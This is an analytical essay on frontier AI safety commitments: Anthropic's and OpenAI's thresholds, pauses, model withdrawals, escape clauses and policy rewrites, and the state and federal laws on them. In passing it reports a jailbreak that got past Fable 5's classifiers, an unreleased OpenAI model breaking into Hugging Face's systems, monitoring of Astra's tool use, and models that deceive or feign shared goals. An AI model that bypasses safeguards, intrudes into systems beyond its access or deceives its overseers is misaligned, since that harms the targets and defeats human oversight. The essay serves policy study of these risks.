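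Anthropic profits from the acceleration it warns about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original October prospectus as making "closing the loop", the use of AI to build better AI, the core of the business plan. On that reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Mowshowitz also found that, apart from embedded evaluators, Anthropic would pace itself only if the whole industry did. Its compute commitments, which Rijo puts at $895.4 billion, give it a strong reason to keep its chips in use.

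An industry-wide rule would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting, so Amodei is right to ask for one. But a law takes time to pass, and the acceleration is already under way. Forethought recommends putting strong technical safeguards in place before automating AI research. Anthropic's broad security upgrade is due on July 1, 2027, almost eight months after the company declared the threshold met. If progress runs at double speed until then, effective compute will have grown more than 16x.

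## What a developer can do after a model overshoots

After a model overshoots, the developer's options depend more on who already has access to it than on how far it overshot. A small overshoot in a model anyone can download may be harder to deal with than a large one in a model only a few employees can use.

| State of the model | What the developer can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
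| Past the trigger, still inside the buffer | Pause training, check the test, finish the safeguards | Lost time and money |
| Past the danger level, not yet released | Lock down or delete the weights, restrict internal use, delay the release | Any theft or internal misuse before the discovery |
| Past the danger level, released on the company's servers | Add filters, limit access to vetted users, withdraw the model | Harm that users have already done, and answers they have saved |
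| Past the danger level, weights published or stolen | Warn likely targets, help them improve their defenses, protect later models | The spread of the weights |

The developer may not know which row applies. A weak test can make a dangerous model appear to be still inside the buffer, and the developer may not detect that someone has stolen a copy of the weights. Securing the weights before analyzing the model is therefore safer.

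### The steps in Anthropic's 2023 policy

The first version of Anthropic's policy covered most of these situations. If a model set off the trigger and the next level's containment measures were ready, the company would apply them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and assess how much risk the model posed.

The next step depended on what the analysis found. Suppose again that the test is meant to go off at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger level is at 6. If the test had gone off at 0.5, the buffer was 12x, and Anthropic could replace the test with a less cautious one. But it had to update the policy, with the board's approval, before it resumed training. This requirement was a useful check, because a company with idle chips has a strong reason to decide that its test was too strict.

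If the model really was close to 6, training would stay paused until Anthropic defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed 6, the company would immediately lock down access to the model's weights. Senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of information security, would then decide whether the danger justified deleting the weights. Anthropic would also hold a detailed post-mortem and promptly change the policy, for instance by testing more often.

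A company can delete a model without starting over. In the earlier example of a training run that reached 8 units, the company could keep the copy from the check at 4 units and delete everything after it. It would lose half the run, or about $39 million if the whole run cost $78 million, as GPT-4's reportedly did. But deletion wouldn't remove copies already stolen, and the staff would still know how to train the model again.

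Under the policy, if Anthropic discovered that testers had underestimated a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. Because of the buffer, Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model.

That expectation holds only if the error is smaller than the buffer. If a model tested just below the trigger and testers underestimated it by 5x, it is still short of the danger level, and stopping new sales while the company investigates is a reasonable response. If they underestimated it by 20x, it is already past the danger level, and existing customers could misuse it just as easily as new ones.

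None of these steps covered weights that had already been stolen. By May 2025 Anthropic had added a security incident involving model weights to the emergencies it would prepare for and rehearse. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic did promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a long pause, and to keep serving customers with older models during one.

### Interim measures and stronger restrictions

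In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic gave itself more options short of deletion. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy could approve interim measures that were quicker to set up but provided the same assurance. For a deployed model, these might include blocking some answers or having a less capable model handle certain subjects. To prevent theft, the company might store the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else.

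If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw a model it couldn't deploy safely and delete the weights of one it couldn't store safely. Deletion had been only a possibility in 2023 but was now a definite commitment. The company thought it would rarely have to delete weights, since interim measures would usually be available.

Storing a model on an isolated network is a believable stopgap, because locking one model away is much easier than running a whole research program in isolation. But a model locked away this thoroughly can't do much useful work, so the company will want to end the arrangement. The policy also let two executives judge whether a stopgap was as good as the real safeguards. They had to share their plan with the board but didn't need its approval.

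Anthropic also promised not to train another model of equal or greater capability until its ASL-3 security was in place. It could then resume training even if the misuse filters weren't ready.

Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind can wait until a model has reached a capability level before choosing some safeguards. This makes it easier for the company to respond to a surprise, but outsiders can't tell beforehand what it will do.

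### A jump past two levels at once

Some policies define the next danger level only when a model reaches the current one. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Waiting meant Anthropic didn't have to guess about distant models, but the approach depends on models staying between the two levels long enough for someone to write the next definition.

Suppose, using invented distances, that the trigger for one danger level is at 1 unit, that danger level is at 6, and the next is at 30. Claude Mythos Preview was perhaps 16 months ahead of the earlier pace on cyber tasks. Adding three months of ordinary growth between checks makes 19 months. At 9x a year, that makes a jump of about 32x between checks plausible, which could take a model from just below the trigger to past both danger levels.

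The developer would then lack both the safeguards and a test for the higher level. It might see that the model had crossed the lower threshold, apply the safeguards for that level and wrongly believe the problem was solved. Anthropic's ASL-3 security, for example, was not meant to stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

By 2025 Anthropic had partly fixed this. Whenever it couldn't show that a model was safely below the ASL-3 threshold, it also had to check whether the model needed ASL-4. It made this check for Claude Opus 4 and ruled ASL-4 out. If the model had needed ASL-4, the company would have had little to apply, because its policy left the ASL-4 safeguards for weapons risks to "a future update" and described interim measures only as substitutes for ASL-3.

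A developer can plan for this case without predicting the right safeguards. It could promise to keep a model in isolated storage, with no release or routine internal use, if it can't determine that the model falls below the next, still undefined level. The model would stay there until the developer had defined that level. Because this default would be costly, it would also give the developer a reason to write its definitions early.

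### OpenAI's Astra model

OpenAI had to fill a similar gap in the summer of 2026. When it revised its framework in 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. A little over a year later, early tests suggested that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

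Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to both events. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and applied its strictest security to all work with Astra. In mid-August, many Astra projects were still waiting to move to computers that met the new standard, so OpenAI did not have all the safeguards ready when it needed them.

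OpenAI also began monitoring Astra whenever it is used with tools. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might be Critical. It confirmed this on September 1, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with stronger protections two days later, 27 days after the initial conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework at the same time.

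The pauses were expensive, which is some evidence that a commitment can still influence a company after a model has overshot. But the break-in gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down, so the pauses can't be credited entirely to its framework. OpenAI was also deciding what counted as adequate protection when the release of a finished product depended on the decision. Even if it chose well, outsiders had no earlier standard to check the decision against.

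### The delay of the Mythos-class models

Anthropic's Mythos-class models are the clearest case of a company holding back a dangerous model until its safeguards were ready. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after spending 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. It had not taken this precaution with earlier models. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that testing then revealed a "striking leap" in cyber skills. It also admits that, late in the process, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

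According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) adds that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known Windows flaw. At that speed, anyone who takes a day to install a security update is exposed for most of that day.

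On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the general public. It gave access to 11 partner organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. It later gave access to about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The public version, Claude Fable 5, came out on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement and 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview. Anthropic released the same underlying model to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions. In Fable 5, classifiers screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 handles the requests they flag, so the finished product includes one of the stopgaps from the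 2025 policy.

Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic got the filters ready quickly by making them broad, so they also blocked most harmless questions about biology and chemistry. It had also doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch and had years of experience with classifiers. A company starting from nothing would probably need much longer than 105 days.

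This shows that a developer can build misuse safeguards after finding a dangerous capability, provided the model stays on its own servers. But it isn't evidence that a written commitment led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, since Anthropic states in a footnote that its policy did not require it to do so. The 2025 version of the policy listed cyber operations only as a subject for continuing assessment, with no threshold or required safeguards. Anthropic withheld the model on its own judgment, and another company with the same rules could have released it.

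Anthropic also did not withhold the model completely. Its rules require a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a much more capable model. The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* argues that this analysis came late, because partners had access well before April 7. Anthropic said in its announcement that many of them had used the model for several weeks. Whether this broke the rule depends on what counts as public deployment. A better rule would require the analysis before anyone outside the company gets access to a model this capable.

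### Withdrawing a model from the company's servers

Three days after the launch, Anthropic had to withdraw both new models. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed the order, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

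The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Public access returned on July 1, after 19 days.

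Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The objection is persuasive on the evidence Anthropic published, because withdrawing one model does little good if others offer the same help. Still, the episode showed that a company can remove a very popular model within hours. Anthropic had not shown that it would do so on its own initiative, when it would bear the losses from a mistaken withdrawal.

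Fable 5's filters also had a safety margin. Anthropic had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small failure would expose something harmless before something dangerous. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique unlocked only requests within this margin. After the withdrawal, Anthropic began working with other companies to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale is based on how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it. For the worst class, Anthropic would begin countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. This is an if-then commitment for models already in use, triggered by a failure of their safeguards.

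Withdrawing a model can't retrieve what users have already obtained from it. An attacker could keep a list of flaws, and a competitor could keep enough answers to train its own model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. If the accusation is true, some of Fable's abilities passed into a model that Anthropic can't withdraw.

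### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that has published a model's weights no longer has the options that Anthropic used in June. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that the developer of a hosted model can restrict it, withdraw it and see who is using it, while anyone with enough computing power can run and adapt a published one. In both 2023 and 2025, Anthropic doubted that a dangerous model with public weights could pass the company's tests for misuse safeguards.

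Moonshot therefore had to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before publishing its weights. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, but this eliminated only some of those skills. Removing data should still hold up better than training a model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing material instead of just switching off its refusals. But much of that material is presumably available elsewhere, so a skilled group could put some of it back. If the remaining skills prove more dangerous than Moonshot expected, the company can change its next model but can't change the weights it has already published.

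Moonshot published the weights some time after releasing the model, so it had a last chance to learn from outside users before it gave up control. Such a delay helps only if the company looks for abilities its own testers missed and is willing to cancel publication.

The remaining response is to make the world less vulnerable to the model. Anthropic said in a 2023 footnote that a model might later need only weaker safeguards if defenses against the relevant attacks improved, which would in effect raise the level of capability that counts as dangerous. Project Glasswing also reduces vulnerability, because once a partner fixes a flaw, no attacker can exploit it, whichever model they use.

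Defenders have limited time for this work. If open models keep trailing the leading closed ones by four to seven months, models with Mythos Preview's hacking skills could be available for download between about August and November 2026, counting from April 7. In government tests reported in TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 got 17 steps into a simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the most capable open model in June.

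Improving defenses works better for software than for biology. A company can send a security update to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast, and a vaccine may not exist. If a model that can help make a pathogen is stolen or published, the response would have to rely on measures such as restrictions on laboratory supplies and faster detection of outbreaks, most of which the developer doesn't control.

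## How companies rewrote commitments as thresholds came near

If the buffer runs out before a model's safeguards are ready, the developer can pause, break its commitment and continue, or change the commitment. Anthropic's misuse filters took months, so delaying a model until they worked was feasible. Security that could stop a state from stealing the model's weights would take years, and Anthropic changed its commitment before it had to keep or break it.

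### The price of each choice

A company loses the most by pausing when its competitors carry on. Suppose it is three months ahead of its nearest rival and needs nine months to finish its safeguards. If it pauses alone, it will be six months behind when it resumes, and the first dangerous model will be delayed by only three months, because the rival will then build one. If both companies pause, the delay is nine months. Pausing alone still means one fewer dangerous model to steal or misuse, but it can't delay the first such model by more than the company's lead.

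A company that openly breaks a commitment loses the trust of its staff and customers, but it can avoid an open breach by deciding that the model hasn't reached the threshold. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to slow down or pause on its own. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but severe consequences for crossing a threshold can make the tests for it less trustworthy.

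Changing the commitment is usually the easiest option. Under its current policy, Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its commitments and must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. The process can still be slow. Karnofsky began pushing for the 2026 rewrite a year before it appeared.

### Escape clauses

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" its 2023 policy and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part. The policy allowed a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, but ordinary competition didn't qualify. Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous language models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

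Later clauses were easier to use:

| Clause | What a competitor has to do | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Scale so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments |
| Karnofsky's suggestion, September 2024 | Ignore the commitments and get close to building more capable models | Stop following the commitments |
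| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while urging the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements |

Karnofsky offered his version as a way to keep careful companies from losing a race to careless ones. At the time, he thought companies interested in if-then commitments would probably develop the next generation's leading models, so he hoped nobody would need the clause soon. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, point out that the October 2024 clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although it appeared only in a footnote.

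OpenAI's clause depends on a public release, so outsiders can check whether the condition has been met. OpenAI also promised to confirm that the risk had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to keep its safeguards more protective, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

That last condition is weaker than it sounds. Suppose one company's release creates a 1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each similar release adds 0.2 percentage points. Each later company could truthfully call its own contribution small, but five such releases would double the risk to 2 percent. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic's clause would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't.

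### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. For weapons risks, it plans on its own to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It lists security at roughly RAND's SL4, the level meant to defend against state-backed groups, only among the industry recommendations, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

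Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but changed the starting point for future ones. As GovAI explains, the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The first of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that its tests left models in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but an uncertain result was poor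 evidence for that.

Politics was another reason. Governments had shifted their attention toward competitiveness and economic growth, and Anthropic saw little progress on safety at the US federal level.

The remaining reason was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at higher levels. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar.

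Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. That is a point in Anthropic's favor, since a weakened definition would have been harder for outsiders to notice than a deleted promise.

The company mainly argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. The lead-time example supports part of this argument, because a lone pause delays danger only by the length of the lead. But any company that believes it is more careful than its competitors can argue the same thing, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

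### The promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic did retain some promises to delay, in an appendix that covers three situations. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
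| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but won't necessarily delay |

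City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that pauses would no longer apply if the company believed it wasn't ahead. This leaves out the second situation, in which Anthropic might have to delay even without a lead if its competitors are all careful. But both promises to delay are narrow, and neither applies if one careless competitor is close behind, because Anthropic then isn't clearly in the lead and its competitors aren't all careful.

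The second promise becomes less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows. If each of four competitors had a 70 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, and these chances were independent, there would be only a 24 percent chance that all four could. Companies are also under the most pressure to cut corners when they have many competitors.

The first two situations became relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that the automated research threshold had been met. The public evidence doesn't clearly place Anthropic in either one. OpenAI's newest models are close to Anthropic's, and no public evidence shows that every leading developer could make a strong argument that its risks are contained.

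Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. The current policy adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Neither statement is a commitment that outsiders could hold the company to.

The new policy also has a counterpart to the old escape clause. Anthropic may conclude that the industry is imposing a high level of risk and still go ahead, partly because its own models add little to that risk. It must then publish how it compares with competitors, what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve it.

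### Whether the thresholds move

The rewrite angered people who had taken the promise to pause literally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Thezvi objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, wrote that the change proved he had been right to call the policy empty. In the LessWrong discussion of Thezvi's piece, a commenter asked for evidence that Yudkowsky had said this beforehand.

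The timing gives critics a better argument. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, which covered models able to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic took the cautious step of publishing a report on sabotage risks anyway. But version 3.0 then removed the threshold and kept only the higher one, for dramatic acceleration.

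Anthropic revised the definition of that higher threshold in April and again in July. After the July change, AI could speed up research dramatically without meeting the threshold if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later. The declaration didn't require a pause, and it is some evidence for Karnofsky's prediction that it would be easier to report risks honestly once doing so had less severe consequences.

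Some critics want companies to follow "retroactive if-then commitments", the promises they would have made several years ago. A cautious person in 2020 might have asked for a pause if AI systems ever appeared to deceive people or pretend to share their goals. Models have since done these things or come close. On this view, companies should pause until safety researchers agree on suitable safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They should do so even if it is unclear whether a model has crossed the line, these critics argue, because a system that looks potentially dangerous is enough reason to stop.

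This is a useful check on people's tendency to find a capability less alarming once they are used to it. But nobody made these promises, so a critic can choose ones that today's models would violate. Some old thresholds were also too cautious, and a strict retroactive rule would have kept companies from correcting them. In 2023 Anthropic treated early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards. A year later it decided that the abilities it had specified didn't require those safeguards, and made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead.

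### Karnofsky's and Amodei's replies

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed itself to pause. But he thinks people should judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a promise is wrong. A rigid promise can commit a company to the wrong work. He worries that the push for ASL-3 security, which emphasized protecting the model weights and limiting how fast data could leave, led Anthropic to neglect many ordinary improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

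He also explains why Anthropic didn't keep the old promise until it had to use the escape clause. He thinks a last-minute change would have encouraged other companies to lower their standards more than an early, openly explained one. He doesn't expect that using the clause would have caused useful alarm either, because in the current political climate, he thinks, pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire people.

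These are reasonable arguments against an automatic pause. Karnofsky also doesn't believe that such a policy would make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI's training pauses over Astra are a partial counterexample, although the Hugging Face break-in gave the company a separate reason to slow down.

Amodei's defense is that a careful company does more good at the frontier than outside it. This depends on Anthropic staying more careful than the companies that would replace it. His promise to stop if AI can't be built safely may be sincere, but it has no test, deadline or named safeguards, so it can't serve as an if-then commitment.

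GovAI's analysts disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think admitting this is better than retaining a promise the company wouldn't honor. They are right about honesty, but the old promise may still have been useful, because employees and journalists can point to a specific promise even if the company would probably break it. The analysts also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the risk reports and published goals that Anthropic introduced alongside them.

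### A test for revisions

A good test of a revision is whether the company would have had the same reason to make it if the safeguards had been ready on time. If so, the reason is probably new evidence or a flaw in the rule. If not, the company is changing the rule because it missed the deadline or expects to miss it.

Anthropic's October 2024 decision to test every six months instead of every three is mostly defensible, because frequent deadlines would have led to hurried tests even if the company had met every one. Its decision to drop the 6x buffer is harder to defend. Anthropic could not measure the buffer, which was evidence that the rule was flawed, but it had no evidence that a smaller buffer was safe, and uncertainty about a margin is normally a reason to make it larger.

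The revision of May 14, 2025 does worse. Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the people its security had to stop, meaning employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft by one of a few employees. That reason doesn't depend on a deadline, but Karnofsky later gave one that does when he wrote that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". The argument about jailbreaks may be correct, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change a year earlier.

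The 2026 rewrite partly passes the test. Even if Anthropic had already built SL4 security, it would have had good reason to publish risk reports and rely less on sharp thresholds, because its test results were ambiguous. Dropping the promise to pause fails the test, because with that security in place Anthropic could have kept the promise with little sacrifice and would have had much less reason to drop it.

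A change that fails this test may still be right. If pausing alone would do more harm than good, a company should not promise to do it, whatever led the company to notice the problem. But the company can't then claim that it made the change because it found the danger to be smaller than it had thought. Anthropic was mostly candid about this, since it gave the difficulty of acting alone as a reason for its change.

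Companies could make the test easier to apply by publishing in advance what evidence would lead them to relax a rule. When they change a rule, they could also keep applying the old one to every model already in training. This would sometimes hold a model to a bad rule for a few months, but it would remove most of the temptation to rewrite a threshold just as a model reaches it. Anthropic makes a softer commitment about the goals in its roadmap, which it will "strive to avoid" weakening simply because it can't achieve them.

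### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of a voluntary framework into a legal duty. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess models against them, apply safeguards and protect unreleased weights. They must follow it and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they have. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

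The fine makes a breach only slightly more expensive, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The damage from a public lawsuit and the law's protection for whistleblowers may deter companies more.

The law does little to stop a company from rewriting its commitments. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission, and the law sets no minimum level of safety for the new version. A company whose safeguards are late can therefore lower its requirement and comply with the lower one. Outsiders can at least apply the test to the published justification.

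A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document it uses to comply with the law. Anthropic covers its SB 53 duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI also has a separate framework for legal compliance. The duty to follow a published framework then applies most clearly to the compliance document. This separation may encourage companies to be ambitious in their voluntary frameworks, but a promise to pause made only in a voluntary framework would be hard to enforce.

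New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. Faster reports would help the state respond to an overshoot that has already caused an incident, but the reporting deadline doesn't set how much buffer a company must leave beforehand.

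### What federal law could add

Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would leave to the companies:

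- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms from their models' unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

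If a regulator had the power to block a model, a developer could still rewrite its own policy, but this wouldn't give it permission to go ahead. A national rule would also put a company that paused at less of a disadvantage, because its American competitors would face the same requirement. Foreign companies might not, so part of Anthropic's collective action argument would still apply.

Requiring approval before release would not address theft during training. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators and growth limits could help before release, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Effective compute would grow 27x in that time at the ordinary rate used earlier, and 729x at double speed. Even if Congress passed the draft immediately, companies' own commitments would have to cover that period.
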